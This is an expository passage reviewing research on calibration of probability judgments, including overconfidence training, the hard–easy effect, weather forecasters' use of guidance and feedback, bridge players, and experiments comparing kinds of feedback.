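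The group also tried to improve people's calibration without personal feedback, mostly with no success. In a 1981 experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, long instructions on what calibration meant and how the experimenters would score it had no observable effect. *The Psychology of Confidence* adds that it did not help to warn people about overconfidence or to have them sort the questions into piles by how much they knew about each. These failures make it less likely that the trainees of 1980 had needed only a clearer explanation of the task.

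In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) improved people's calibration without feedback by asking them to write down a reason why their chosen answer might be wrong. Writing a reason in favour made no difference, presumably because people were already thinking of such reasons. In a companion experiment, confidence correlated 0.66 with the strength of the first reason people gave for their chosen answer, and 0.00 with the strength of the first reason they gave for the answer they had rejected.

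If neglect of contrary evidence is one source of overconfidence, people who learn only to attach different probabilities to the same feelings of confidence will still neglect that evidence. Their new probabilities will work as long as the neglect distorts their confidence by about the same amount on each question, but may be wrong for a different kind of question. This would fit the limited transfer that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found, with modest gains on several related tasks and none on two others, though they reported that they did not know why the training sometimes failed to generalise.

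### The hard–easy effect

A correction learned on one set of questions can fail on another simply because the new set is easier or harder. The reason is the hard–easy effect, which arises because confidence rises with accuracy, but by less. According to Stone and Opel's rough boundaries for two-choice questions, people are overconfident when they get 50–70% right, underconfident when they get 80–100% right, and best calibrated in between.

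Lichtenstein and colleagues report that across 16 experiments and parts of experiments, average accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The correlation between the two was 0.91, so people clearly noticed that some tests were harder than others, but they didn't adjust their confidence enough.

Much of the apparent difference in people's calibration skill reflects how difficult they find the task. In one of these experiments, people tried to tell European from American handwriting. Those who had first studied labelled examples got 71% right and were much better calibrated than those who had studied unlabelled ones, who got 51% right. Stone and Opel note that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff attributed this to the hard–easy effect and not to any gain in calibration skill. In another experiment, psychology graduate students got 76% right on both psychology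 and general-knowledge questions and were equally well calibrated on both, so expertise in a subject did not improve calibration beyond its effect on the number of right answers.

Part of the effect can be an artifact of the analysis. If a researcher labels questions "hard" because many participants got them wrong, some of those questions will be ones that participants missed through bad luck. Participants will then look more overconfident on the hard questions than they really are, and more underconfident on the easy ones. For a fair test, researchers have to decide which questions are hard before anyone answers them.

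### The follow-up of August 1980

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, built such a test and gave it to three groups. Sixteen of the 24 people from the training experiments agreed to return. Six had finished the 11-session course a year earlier, and the other ten had finished the three-session course three to six months earlier. Thirteen untrained people came through a state employment office. The eight "experts" were psychologists and research assistants who knew the research on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff dropped one trained and one untrained person who had apparently misread some of the instructions.

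Everyone answered 500 two-choice questions. Of these, 289 asked which of two places had more people, 111 asked which of two cities was farther from a third, and 100 asked which of two historical events came first. Each question involved comparing two numbers, and the authors assumed that closer numbers would make a question harder. They divided the larger number by the smaller and called the 250 questions with the highest ratios easy and the rest hard. This worked well, as people got 81.4% of the easy questions right and 57.8% of the hard ones.

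| | Untrained (12) | Trained (15) | Researchers (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion correct | 0.684 | 0.677 | 0.750 |
| Average confidence | 0.741 | 0.648 | 0.682 |
| Overconfidence (+) or underconfidence (−) | +0.057 | −0.029 | −0.068 |
| Calibration score | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Share of answers given 100% confidence | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Proportion of those correct | 85% | 96% | 97% |
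| Sensitivity ratio | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The calibration score is the reliability term from Murphy's formula, so lower is better. The trained group's 0.0055 corresponds to a typical gap of about 7 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, compared with about 11 for the untrained group. The trained group scored significantly better than both other groups. The researchers' scores did not differ significantly from those of the untrained people, but all eight researchers were underconfident, while eleven of the twelve untrained people were overconfident.

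The benefit of training appeared to have lasted for months, but the evidence is weaker than a before-and-after comparison would be, because the untrained group consisted of different people. A third of the original trainees did not return, and those who did may have been the keener ones. The authors also asked the trained people and the researchers to be as well calibrated as possible, but did not ask this of the untrained people.

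The researchers' underconfidence suggests that people can learn from others' mistakes, but can also overcorrect. Years earlier, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had tested 19 of their colleagues at the Oregon Research Institute, who were similar to the researchers but knew nothing about calibration. These colleagues were severely overconfident. The authors concluded that the researchers had overcorrected because they were determined to avoid overconfidence. They suggested that readers who now knew about both errors should be able to do better, and offered to score the first 40 who wrote in to try.

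#### Sensitivity to difficulty

The sensitivity ratio measures how far confidence keeps up with changes in difficulty:

sensitivity ratio = (average confidence on easy questions − average confidence on hard questions) / (proportion correct on easy questions − proportion correct on hard questions)

A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a ratio of 0 means that a person is equally confident on both sets. Accuracy was about 24 points higher on the easy questions than on the hard ones, so a ratio of 0.30 means that confidence was only about 7 points higher. The trained group was no better than the untrained group on this measure, since chance could easily produce the difference between 0.30 and 0.37. The researchers were significantly more sensitive than either group, but they still made only 60% of the adjustment they needed.

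Answers given 50% confidence should have been pure guesses, but on easy questions all three groups got 58–60% of them right. People often knew more than they realised, and those who had studied the meaning of "50%" did hardly better than the rest.

Training had apparently lowered people's confidence without making it more responsive. The trained group's average confidence was 9 points lower than the untrained group's, although their accuracy was almost the same. A uniform reduction like that improves calibration on a hard test, where people start out overconfident, and worsens it on an easy one.

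Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warned that the trained group might not be better calibrated in general. Every group has some level of difficulty at which its overconfidence and underconfidence balance out. They estimated that level at 78% correct for the untrained group, 63% for the trained group and 58% for the researchers. The trained group got 67% right in the last round of training and 68% on the new test, so they may have been well calibrated on the new test only because it happened to be as hard as the ones they had trained on.

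The figures in the table allow a rough check. If a group's sensitivity ratio is *s*, then each extra point of accuracy raises its confidence by *s* points and so lowers its overconfidence by 1 − *s* points. Overconfidence therefore reaches zero at

accuracy on this test + overconfidence / (1 − *s*).

This is about 64% correct for the trained group (67.7 − 2.9/0.70), about 77% for the untrained group (68.4 + 5.7/0.63), and 58% for the researchers (75.0 − 6.8/0.40). All three are within about a point of the authors' estimates.

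By the same arithmetic, on a test with 55% correct, the untrained group would be overconfident by about 14 points and the trained group by about 6. With 80% correct, the untrained group would be underconfident by less than 2 points and the trained group by more than 11. The two groups' average errors would be equal in size at about 70% correct, on a test only slightly easier than the one they took. These figures are extrapolated from group averages and ignore errors that cancel out within a test, but they support the authors' caution. Anyone who trains on questions of one difficulty and then moves to much easier ones could end up worse calibrated than with no training.

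Lichtenstein and colleagues had half expected this in 1976, when they wrote that people might need separate training on hard and easy tasks for the benefit to generalise. Even then, people might learn only two corrections and would still have to know which to apply. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff doubted that this would come naturally. To most people, an easy question is one they feel sure about, so its difficulty doesn't seem like separate information. A sensitive judge might have to notice a feeling of confidence, separately recognise that the question belongs to a difficult type, and then lower the stated probability. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff both scored above average for sensitivity even among the experts, but they had not consciously done this and couldn't explain how they had managed it.

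*The Psychology of Confidence* later described the experts as no more sensitive to difficulty than untrained people, but the ratios in the 1980 report contradict this. Its broader conclusion, that people must change how they think and not just the numbers they produce to become more sensitive, still fits the trained group.

### Doubts about the aim of training

In June 1981 Lichtenstein and colleagues updated their review of the field. In the 1976 version, they had complained that there was little research on how training could help. They now concluded that training could improve calibration, but "only to a limited extent".

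People who needed probabilities from experts were more hopeful. *Expert Estimation of Human Error Probabilities in Nuclear Power Plant Operations* (Stillwell, Seaver and Schwartz, 1982) reviewed the evidence for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which wanted estimates of how often plant operators would make mistakes. Where earlier studies had found experts better than other people at stating probabilities, the crucial factor was knowledge of statistics, not of the subject. Stillwell and colleagues recommended using any available training time to teach plant experts some probabilistic thinking. The failure of long instructions in Oregon suggests that explanation alone would not be enough, and that the experts would also need to see their own results.

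Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, raised a more basic objection by asking when a person whose probabilities are consistent with one another should expect to be calibrated. A person who knows how all the previous events turned out before making each new judgment should always expect to be calibrated. Without that knowledge, a person to whom the order of the events makes no difference should expect to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent.

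Suppose someone answers a hundred questions about city populations with a single rule of thumb, and thinks the rule is equally likely to be good, giving 90% right answers, or useless, giving 50%. This person should state a 70% probability of being right on each question. But they expect to get either about 90 answers right or about 50, and will look badly miscalibrated either way despite reasoning correctly. If they learned the answer after each question, they would soon find out whether the rule worked and change the stated probability to match.

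Kadane and Lichtenstein did not think this overturned the findings of widespread overconfidence. A person in the example is as likely to be underconfident as overconfident, so the argument doesn't explain why so many people are overconfident. They did suggest that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". Their condition also distinguishes the trainees of 1980, who never learned an answer, from weather forecasters, who usually know whether it rained yesterday before they state a probability for tomorrow.

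## Explaining the forecasters' record, 1981–1987

By the early 1980s, psychologists knew that weather forecasters were well calibrated about rain and that most people were badly calibrated about general knowledge. There were several possible explanations for the difference. Forecasters had years of practice and soon found out whether it had rained. They had computer guidance and knew a great deal about their subject. They also judged the same kind of event repeatedly, whereas quiz questions covered topics as different as potatoes and city populations.

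Practice with feedback was already a popular explanation. Hogarth concluded in a 1975 review that experts can give meaningful probabilities when they forecast repeatedly and learn how accurate they were (quoted in Onkal and Muradoglu, 1995, *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices*). But hardly anyone had tested this on forecasters at work. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, listed forecasters' use of feedback among the subjects that still needed experiments.

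### The Zierikzee experiment

An experiment at Zierikzee in the Netherlands provided such a test. Daan and Murphy published early Dutch results in 1982, and in 1984 they compared the experiment's first and second years. Murphy (1985) summarised the comparison in *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts*. Between the two years, the forecasters received performance feedback on their calibration. Onkal and Muradoglu report that such feedback was effective both at Zierikzee and in another field study of weather forecasters, published by Murphy and colleagues in 1985.

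These are the most direct results on the question because they come from working forecasters predicting real weather. They also fit poorly with the popular explanation. The Dutch forecasters could see what the weather did throughout the first year. If a summary of their record then improved their probabilities, they had not learned everything they could about their own errors from the daily outcomes. Similarly, according to Onkal and Muradoglu, Fischer found in a 1982 laboratory study that knowledge of results alone did not make people's probability forecasts more accurate overall.

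By the second year the forecasters had seen their records, but they had also spent a year stating probabilities, so simply comparing the two years cannot separate the effects of feedback and experience. One way to separate them would be to show half the forecasters their records after the first year and the other half after the second. Both halves would then have equal experience during the second year, but only one would have had feedback. Even this might fail in a small office, where colleagues talk and read each other's forecasts.

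Other evidence gives some reason to credit the feedback. Practice without a summary of the record did not help the Adamses' control group, and it did not clearly improve the temperature forecasts in Denver and Milwaukee. However, a forecaster new to probabilities might improve a good deal in the first year just by getting used to the scale.

The weather also differs from year to year, which can make forecasters look better or worse even when their habits have not changed. Suppose forecasters give an event an average chance of 30% in each of two years, and it happens 20% of the time in the first year and 30% in the second. Their tendency to overstate the chance disappears from the record, although they have learned nothing. Brier scores are also hard to compare between years, because their uncertainty term changes with the base rate.

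### Did forecasters borrow their calibration from guidance?

Some guidance already comes as a probability, so forecasters might look well calibrated because they copy it. From December 1972 to March 1973, Murphy and Winkler tested how much guidance changed the judgments of nine experienced forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and six in Seattle. Lichtenstein and colleagues later found that the 7,188 probabilities from this experiment were too high.

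The guidance came from PEATMOS, a system that combined a numerical model of the atmosphere with statistics on the model's past output. If the model predicted a relative humidity of 80%, for example, the statistics showed how often measurable rain had followed such a prediction. Probabilities calculated this way match past frequencies by construction, and should be well calibrated as long as the model and the climate behave as before. Forecasters could therefore have become well calibrated by following the guidance.

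Whenever they were on public forecasting duty, the forecasters first studied everything except PEATMOS and wrote down their rain probabilities. Then they looked at the PEATMOS probabilities and made a second set of forecasts, which the experimenters treated as official. The Great Falls office covered five places and the Seattle office two. For each place, forecasters gave probabilities for three successive twelve-hour periods.

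To measure the influence of the guidance, Murphy and Winkler calculated how far each forecast moved towards it:

shift = (second forecast − first forecast) / (PEATMOS forecast − first forecast)

A shift of 0 means the forecaster ignored the guidance, and a shift of 1 means the forecaster adopted it. The average was 0.18 in Great Falls and 0.20 in Seattle, excluding cases where the guidance and the first forecast already agreed. A forecaster who began at 40% and saw a PEATMOS probability of 60% would typically have ended at about 44%, if the scale allowed that value.

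Such small changes made almost no difference to the scores. The second forecasts scored slightly better than the first in Great Falls and slightly worse in Seattle. PEATMOS did slightly better than the forecasters in Great Falls and worse in Seattle. Calibration appeared to follow the same pattern, though the number of forecasts at each probability was limited.

In Seattle the average probability from PEATMOS was 42.8%. The forecasters averaged 34.9% before they saw it and 35.1% afterwards. If they had moved a fifth of the way toward PEATMOS on every occasion, their average would have risen to about 36.5%. They must have made their proportionally larger adjustments mostly where the gap was small or where PEATMOS gave the lower figure. In effect, they disregarded most of the extra probability of rain in the guidance, and the scores suggest they were right to do so.

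The Great Falls forecasters probably gave the guidance too little weight. Suppose that someone had mechanically combined the two forecasts, putting a fixed weight *w* on the guidance and 1 − *w* on the forecaster's first probability. Let F be the forecaster's Brier score, G the score of the guidance, and D the mean squared difference between the two sets of probabilities. The score of the combination is

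(1 − w)F + wG − w(1 − w)D,

and the weight that minimises it is

w = ½ + (F − G) / 2D.

If the forecaster and the guidance score equally well, the best weight for the guidance is exactly one half, and the more they disagree, the more combining them improves the score. In Great Falls the guidance scored slightly better, so with hindsight its best weight was more than one half, but the forecasters moved their forecasts less than a fifth of the way toward it. In Seattle the best weight was below one half, yet the average shift was almost the same.

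This is good evidence that these forecasters were not copying PEATMOS, but it only weakly supports the idea that forecasters can be well calibrated without guidance. Their calibration in the experiment was poor, both before and after they saw the PEATMOS probabilities. They had also looked at all the other available information before making their first forecasts, so those forecasts were not unaided. Murphy and Winkler point out that showing the forecasters PEATMOS last probably made its influence look smaller than it would be in ordinary work. They also note that mountains and other local features strongly affect rain at these places, and that PEATMOS did not yet handle them satisfactorily. Forecasters on the plains might have had more reason to follow it.

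Forecasters could also have improved their calibration more slowly, by learning from the guidance. A forecaster who regularly sees that the statistics support only a 30% chance in a certain situation may start to forecast 30% without consulting it. An experiment that compares forecasts made a few minutes apart would miss this effect. The effect would also be hard to distinguish from learning from outcomes, since the guidance itself summarizes past outcomes.

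American forecasters' rain probabilities were generally more skilful than those in their objective guidance for periods 12 to 24 hours ahead, but only about equally skilful for longer lead times. Their advantage at the shorter lead times shows that they added information or judgment of their own, which would improve resolution, but it does not show where their calibration came from.

### Knowledge of the subject

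After their temperature experiment in Denver, Murphy and Winkler suggested another explanation, the forecasters' knowledge of meteorology. The two forecasters who used fixed-width ranges were overconfident, but less so than the people in many laboratory studies, and Murphy and Winkler reasoned that most of those people were not experts in what they were asked about.

Physicians are a difficult case for this explanation. In a 1981 study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, physicians estimated the chance that patients with a cough had pneumonia. When the estimates were close to 90%, only about 20% of the patients had it. Physicians know a great deal about pneumonia, so knowledge of a subject is clearly not enough for good calibration. They get much worse feedback than forecasters do, because many patients recover without a firm diagnosis or never come back. But physicians may also overstate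 the chance of a dangerous illness because missing it would be worse than a false alarm, much as the Salt Lake City forecasters may have overstated the chance of rain.

### Keren's related items

The psychologist Gideon Keren proposed that the structure of the task matters. In *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge* (1987), he distinguished related items, which are similar enough for the outcome of one to inform judgment of the next, from the unrelated questions of a typical quiz. Daily rain forecasts are related items. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain for a certain wind and pressure pattern and the day stays dry, the forecaster can use that result the next time the pattern appears. By contrast, learning where potatoes come from hardly helps a quiz player judge which of two cities is larger.

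Relatedness may also protect a forecaster from the hard–easy effect. The Oregon trainees seem to have learned a uniform correction, which suits only one level of difficulty. But a forecaster who stays at one station sees roughly the same mix of easy and difficult days each year, so a simple correction can keep working.

#### The bridge study

Keren tested the idea on bridge players. In bridge, two partnerships bid for the right to play a contract, which commits the winning side to take at least a certain number of the thirteen tricks. They then play the hand and find out within minutes whether the contract succeeds. A pair that bids too high is penalised, and one that bids too low misses points it could have won. Good bidding therefore depends on judging the chances of different contracts, although players do not normally put a number on them.

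Keren asked players for the probability that the contract would succeed.

| | Experts (16) | Amateurs (28) |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated probability minus proportion of contracts that succeeded | −0.046 | +0.107 |
| Success of contracts rated certain | 100% | 78% |

The experts understated the chance of success by less than 5 percentage points on average. The amateurs overstated it by almost 11 points, and more than a fifth of their "certain" contracts failed. The experts' result shows that people outside meteorology can be well calibrated without probabilistic guidance to copy.

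Relatedness and quick feedback cannot explain the difference between the two groups, however, because the amateurs also played hand after hand under the same rules and quickly saw each result. The experts may be better calibrated because they have played far more hands and studied them more carefully. Selection could also produce the difference, since players who are bad at judging a contract's chances tend to lose and so are less likely to become experts. Following the same amateurs for years as they improved would help separate these explanations.

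Unlike weather forecasters, bridge players also influence the outcome. An amateur may correctly see that the cards are good enough for the contract and then lose it through a mistake, so an accurate probability has to allow for such mistakes. Experts make fewer of them, so a probability based on the cards alone is more accurate for experts. Some of the amateurs' overstatement may therefore come from misjudging their own play rather than the hand.

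The differences in the table measure a general tendency to overstate or understate success, not overconfidence specifically. The 78% success rate for "certain" contracts could reflect either general optimism or probabilities that are too extreme at both ends.

#### The same meteorologists on general knowledge

Keren also reported that meteorologists who were well calibrated about the weather were no better calibrated than students on general-knowledge questions. If so, their skill is specific to forecasting. The comparison also counts against the idea that meteorology attracts unusually cautious people, or that training in probability makes people well calibrated about everything, since either would have given the meteorologists an advantage on the general-knowledge questions.

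This is a lot to conclude from one comparison. Keren later cited a 1985 paper for it, but only that citation can be found. Without the number of meteorologists or their scores, nobody can tell whether the study could have detected a modest advantage. Because of the hard–easy effect, the comparison would also be fair only if both groups found the questions about equally difficult.

Even so, the claim agrees with other evidence that forecasters can be well calibrated for one kind of event but not another. In St. Louis, experienced forecasters gave reliable probabilities of rain at single points, but their probabilities of rain somewhere in the area were much too low. Expected coverage was also unfamiliar to them, yet Murphy and Winkler found that their forecasts of it equalled their average point probability on 92.9% of occasions, as the mathematics requires. The failure was specific to area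 probability, and forecasters would not normally have received outcomes for that event because the official record came from a single gauge.

The St. Louis result suggests that items have to be related in the right way, not just similar, since rain at the gauge and rain anywhere in the city are similar events.

#### How far the idea goes

Psychologists were already arguing about whether findings from quizzes apply to forecasts. According to Onkal and Muradoglu, Fischhoff and MacGregor argued in 1982 that they do, but Wright and Ayton disputed this in 1986, as did Ronis and Yates in 1987. Keren's account implies that results from quizzes and forecasts would differ, because a typical quiz consists of unrelated items and gives people little chance to learn from one answer to the next.

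But people can improve on unrelated items if they see a summary of their record, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees did. The trainees' feelings of confidence were comparable across questions, even though the questions had little in common. Having related items seems to matter most for people who have to learn from individual outcomes instead of a summary.

It is also difficult to say in advance which tasks count as related. Pratt's cinema expert predicted one kind of figure with regular feedback and still gave ranges that were too narrow. Films may differ too much to count as related items, but the days that weather forecasters predict also differ. If researchers decide that items are unrelated only after people fail to learn from them, no result could disprove the explanation. A fair test would measure how well past outcomes predict new ones before anyone looks at the judges' calibration.

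### What a rational judge should expect

Kadane and Lichtenstein reached a similar distinction through probability theory. In their analysis, a coherent judge who knows every earlier outcome always expects to be calibrated, but a judge without feedback can generally expect this only if the events are independent.

The reason is that errors tend to average out. An error is the outcome, coded 1 or 0, minus the stated probability. A judge who knows every earlier outcome has already used any pattern in the earlier errors, so the next error has an expected value of zero whatever came before. The errors are therefore uncorrelated, and the standard deviation of their average over *n* judgments is at most 1/(2√n), which is 5 percentage points for 100 judgments and 1.6 points for 1,000. By the judge's own probabilities, a large gap between average probability and observed frequency becomes less likely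 as the number of judgments grows.

Without feedback, one mistaken belief can affect every answer. Take again the person who says 70% for every city-population question because the rule of thumb may give either 90% or 50% right answers. The errors share a cause, so they do not cancel out, and the standard deviation of the average error over *n* questions is

√(0.04 + 0.17/n).

For 100 questions this is just over 20 percentage points, and asking more questions will never bring it below 20.

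Feedback removes the problem quickly. If the person learns each answer and gets nine of the first ten right, the rule is about 98% likely to be the good one, by Bayes' theorem. The person should then assign an 89% probability to getting the next answer right. If five of the ten had been wrong, the person would have become almost certain that the rule was useless and assigned a probability close to 50%.

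Weather forecasters nearly meet this ideal. A forecaster in Great Falls gave fifteen probabilities at once, for five places and three periods, before learning any of the outcomes. If a front arrived late, many of the fifteen could be wrong together. In the worst case, 100 such batches would provide no more information than 100 separate judgments, even if the forecaster learned every outcome before the next batch. But forecasters learn the outcomes within a day or two, so they can still correct a lasting error, and a long record will contain many batches.

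The result does not show that feedback makes people calibrated, because it concerns only what judges expect given their own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose the rule of thumb gives only 30% right answers, a possibility the person never considered. As wrong answers accumulate, the person concludes that the rule is useless and settles at 50% confidence, which is 20 points too high. The person has followed Bayes' theorem at every step and still expects to be calibrated on the next hundred questions. Dawid found this certainty embarrassing for the theory.

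A forecaster who allows for every possibility can also learn too slowly. Two forecasters might both start out believing that a certain wind brings rain 30% of the time, but one holds the belief as firmly as if it rested on 1,000 past days, and the other as if it rested on 10. If it then rains on 50 of the next 100 days with that wind, the first should forecast about 32% and the second about 48%. Both are coherent and received the same feedback, but only the second is close to the recent frequency. If the 50 wet days were a fluke, however, the first would be better calibrated the following year.

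## Which kind of feedback works, 1988–2004

Forecasters at work get outcome and environmental feedback together, and sometimes performance feedback too. From the late 1980s, researchers tried to separate their effects by giving each group of people the same task but a different kind of feedback.

### Four kinds of feedback on football forecasts

In 1992 Benson and Önkal published an experiment in which people stated probabilities for the results of football games. Everyone made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. The experiment compared outcome feedback with three kinds of performance feedback. Calibration feedback and resolution feedback each dealt with one component of the Brier score. Covariance feedback used a different way of splitting the score, developed by the psychologist Frank Yates. Its main terms are bias (the average stated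 probability minus the base rate), slope (the average probability given to events that happened minus the average given to events that did not) and scatter (variation in the probabilities unrelated to the outcomes).

For instance, the forecaster who said 80% on 20 days and 10% on 80 days gave an average chance of 48% on the days when it rained and 16% on the days when it didn't. The slope is the difference between these averages, 0.32.

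Only calibration feedback clearly helped. It improved calibration and made people less likely to state probabilities that were too high, but according to Stone and Opel it did not improve discrimination. Outcome feedback had very little effect. Resolution and covariance feedback did not do much better, because telling people that they discriminate poorly gives them no information about which team will win.

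The improvement came in one step, between the second and third sessions. In the Oregon experiments of 1980, nearly all the improvement had followed the first round of feedback, but each trainee had answered 200 questions by then. The football forecasters had made only 55 forecasts before their first feedback and 110 before their second, so their errors may have become clear only after two rounds.

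People who received performance feedback also began to round their probabilities, for example from 0.73 to 0.7, and those who received calibration or resolution feedback used fewer different probabilities. This can improve a calibration score without improving judgment. Chance alone gives even a perfectly calibrated person who spreads *n* forecasts over *K* different probabilities an average reliability term of about *K* × p(1 − p) / *n*. With 55 forecasts and p(1 − p) around 0.2, that is 0.07 for twenty probabilities and 0.04 for ten, unless the researcher groups similar probabilities before scoring. But rounding probably explains little of the gain from calibration feedback, because people who received resolution feedback also used fewer probabilities and performed about the same as those who received outcome feedback.

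Calibration feedback does not always work. Sieck and Arkes asked people to judge from five cues whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide. The participants were highly overconfident, and in two experiments neither outcome feedback nor calibration feedback reduced their overconfidence. An enhanced form of calibration feedback reduced it in a third experiment. In a 1999 study, Bornstein and Zickafoose found that feedback about overconfidence lowered people's confidence but improved neither calibration nor resolution. That can happen if people lower their confidence on every answer, including those on which they were already underconfident.

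### A disputed gain in resolution

Sharp, Cutler and Penrod (1988), in *Performance feedback improves the resolution of confidence judgments*, had reported nearly the opposite result. According to Pulford and Colman (1997), in *Overconfidence*, people took general-knowledge tests over four weeks, and some of them received a detailed statistical breakdown of their performance on a similar test the week before. Their resolution improved, but their calibration and overconfidence did not change significantly.

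This result is puzzling because one would not expect performance feedback alone to improve discrimination. Stone and Opel suspect an artifact. Sharp and colleagues had people supply their own answers instead of choosing between two, and dropped the questions people left blank, more than a third of the total, so there were few judgments per person. If the feedback made people more anxious about being evaluated, they may have used a wider variety of probabilities, and that alone raises the resolution score.

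Small groups of answers differ by chance, which inflates resolution scores. Someone whose confidence is unrelated to their accuracy should have a resolution of zero, but the expected score over *n* answers sorted into *K* groups is (*K* − 1) × b(1 − b) / *n*, where *b* is the proportion correct. With 40 answers, half of them right, the expected score is 0.025 for five groups and 0.056 for ten. Yaniv, Yates and Smith (1991), in *Measures of discrimination skill in probabilistic judgment*, adapted Murphy's index to remove this kind of bias.

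Stone and Opel's explanation is plausible but unproven. It requires that feedback increased the number of different probabilities people used, but in the football experiment calibration and resolution feedback reduced that number. Still, the evidence that performance feedback improves discrimination is weak, because resolution improved in only one of three experiments, and that experiment had the fewest usable answers.

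### The art-history experiment

Earlier studies had tested performance feedback and environmental feedback on different tasks, so the tasks could have caused the difference in results. Stone and Opel tested both kinds of feedback on the same task. They recruited 84 psychology students who knew little about art and showed them slides, mostly of paintings and sculptures. For each slide, the students saw the names of two periods, such as medieval and Renaissance, and stated the probability that the work came from the later one.

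Asking about the later period, rather than the chance of being right, allowed a fairer measure of discrimination. For example, a well-calibrated doctor who always gives either a 75% or a 25% chance that a baby will be a boy separates boys from girls fairly well. But if the researcher records only how confident the doctor was of being right, every forecast becomes 75%, and the doctor appears to have no discrimination.

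The students judged 100 slides before training and another 100 afterwards. Half of each set were hard and half easy, according to how a separate group of 50 students had done on them. Between the two tests, the students spent about 45 minutes in one of three groups:

- Performance feedback (29 students). Each student saw a calibration curve for the first 100 slides and discussed it with an experimenter for two to five minutes. The experimenter particularly advised against extreme probabilities where they were not justified.
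- Environmental feedback (30 students). The students attended a half-hour lecture on art history, with a handout listing five to ten characteristics of each period, and then practised on 20 slides from the first test.
- No feedback (25 students). The students did an unrelated task.

In the table, overconfidence is in percentage points and a higher discrimination score is better.

| Slides and training | Correct, before | After | Overconfidence, before | After | Discrimination, before | After |
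|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, performance feedback | 56% | 58% | +19 | +11 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Hard, environmental feedback | 57% | 71% | +18 | +18 | 0.054 | 0.092 |
| Hard, no feedback | 58% | 60% | +19 | +17 | 0.055 | 0.056 |
| Easy, performance feedback | 73% | 75% | +4 | −2 | 0.106 | 0.116 |
| Easy, environmental feedback | 74% | 81% | +4 | +11 | 0.109 | 0.141 |
| Easy, no feedback | 75% | 79% | +5 | +2 | 0.112 | 0.135 |

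Performance feedback reduced overconfidence without improving discrimination. The lecture improved discrimination but did not reduce overconfidence, which it made considerably worse on the easy slides. On the hard slides, each benefit was significantly larger than the change in the group without feedback. Neither benefit was significantly larger on the easy slides, partly because the students without feedback unexpectedly discriminated better the second time.

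#### Why the lecture increased overconfidence

Adding overconfidence to the proportion correct in the table gives average confidence, which the lecture raised by about 15 points on the hard slides and 14 on the easy ones. Accuracy rose by 14 points on the hard slides but only 7 on the easy ones. The students apparently felt that the lecture had helped them equally with both sets, although it helped much less with the easy slides, where they had less to gain.

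Stone and Opel consider this reasonable. The students knew they had learned something but had no way to find out how much. The handout also presented each period's characteristics as fairly firm rules, which may have led students to expect that they could now identify almost anything. In the earlier handwriting experiment, people who studied labelled examples became less overconfident, perhaps because they had to work out their own rules and so expected less of those rules.

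In a 1965 study by Oskamp, clinical psychologists and students answered difficult questions about a man named Joseph Kidd as they read more and more about him. At first their confidence roughly matched their accuracy, but it kept rising as they read, while their accuracy barely changed.

#### Two abilities

Performance feedback reduced overconfidence without improving discrimination, while the lecture improved discrimination but not calibration in the same 45 minutes. These results can't be explained by one measure being harder to improve than the other, so Stone and Opel conclude that the two reflect separate abilities. They call these substantive expertise, which is knowledge of the subject, and calibration expertise, which is the ability to turn that knowledge into suitable probabilities.

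Stone and Opel think this may explain why doctors and clinical psychologists often give poor probability estimates. Their education covers the signs of illness thoroughly but rarely teaches them how to express what they know as a probability, whereas meteorologists receive some training in calibration.

The evidence for a separate calibration ability is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the lecture. After performance feedback, students mostly gave probabilities between 30% and 70% and rarely used 0% or 100%, the most common answers in the other two groups. They may just have been following the experimenter's advice to avoid extremes. Their confidence fell by 6 points on the hard slides and 4 on the easy ones, where they ended up slightly underconfident. They also took the second test right after the feedback, with their calibration curves in front of them, so the experiment can't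 show whether the improvement would have lasted or carried over to another subject.

Performance feedback also helped less overall than its effect on overconfidence suggests. A student who said 50% for every hard slide would have had a Brier score of 0.25. Before training, all three groups did worse than this, with scores between 0.286 and 0.293. The lecture brought the score down to 0.233, but performance feedback brought it down only to 0.259, so the students who received it would still have done better by saying 50% every time.

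### Stock prices in Istanbul

Stock prices offer students much less to learn than medieval paintings do. In an efficient market, prices already reflect all available information, so no forecaster can keep beating the market. Onkal and Muradoglu expected the young Istanbul exchange to be less efficient than New York's, and so somewhat easier to predict. In late 1991, they asked 68 business students to forecast weekly price changes for Istanbul's 34 most heavily traded stocks. Each student divided 100% probability among six ranges, from a fall of more than 10% to a rise of more than 10%.

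The experiment ran for four weeks. One group of students received only the actual closing prices. A second group also saw each price change marked beside their own forecasts. A third group received all of this plus performance feedback, which included an overall score, a calibration score, and a comparison of the average probability they had given each range with how often prices had fallen in it.

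In the first week, the typical student in every group scored worse than someone who gave all six ranges the same probability. By the fourth week, calibration scores had improved in all three groups, which Onkal and Muradoglu take as evidence that feedback of any kind helps. However, the study had no group without feedback for comparison, because anyone could look up the prices.

The calibration score in this experiment also differs from Murphy's reliability term. It compares a student's average probability for each range with how often prices fell in that range, so a student could have a perfect score and still be badly overconfident about individual stocks. The score also depends on the market. A student who gave every range one-sixth each week, and so learned nothing, would have improved from 0.079 to 0.057. The median in the group that received only prices improved only slightly more,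 from 0.061 to 0.035. The other two groups improved about twice as much as that group, from 0.088 to 0.030 and from 0.078 to 0.029.

Stocks also tend to rise and fall together, so one week's 34 forecasts provide much less evidence than 34 independent ones. In the second week, the median calibration score in all three groups jumped to about 0.37. Someone who copied the previous week's frequencies would have done almost as badly, at 0.36, so the market had evidently changed in a way that was not apparent from past prices.

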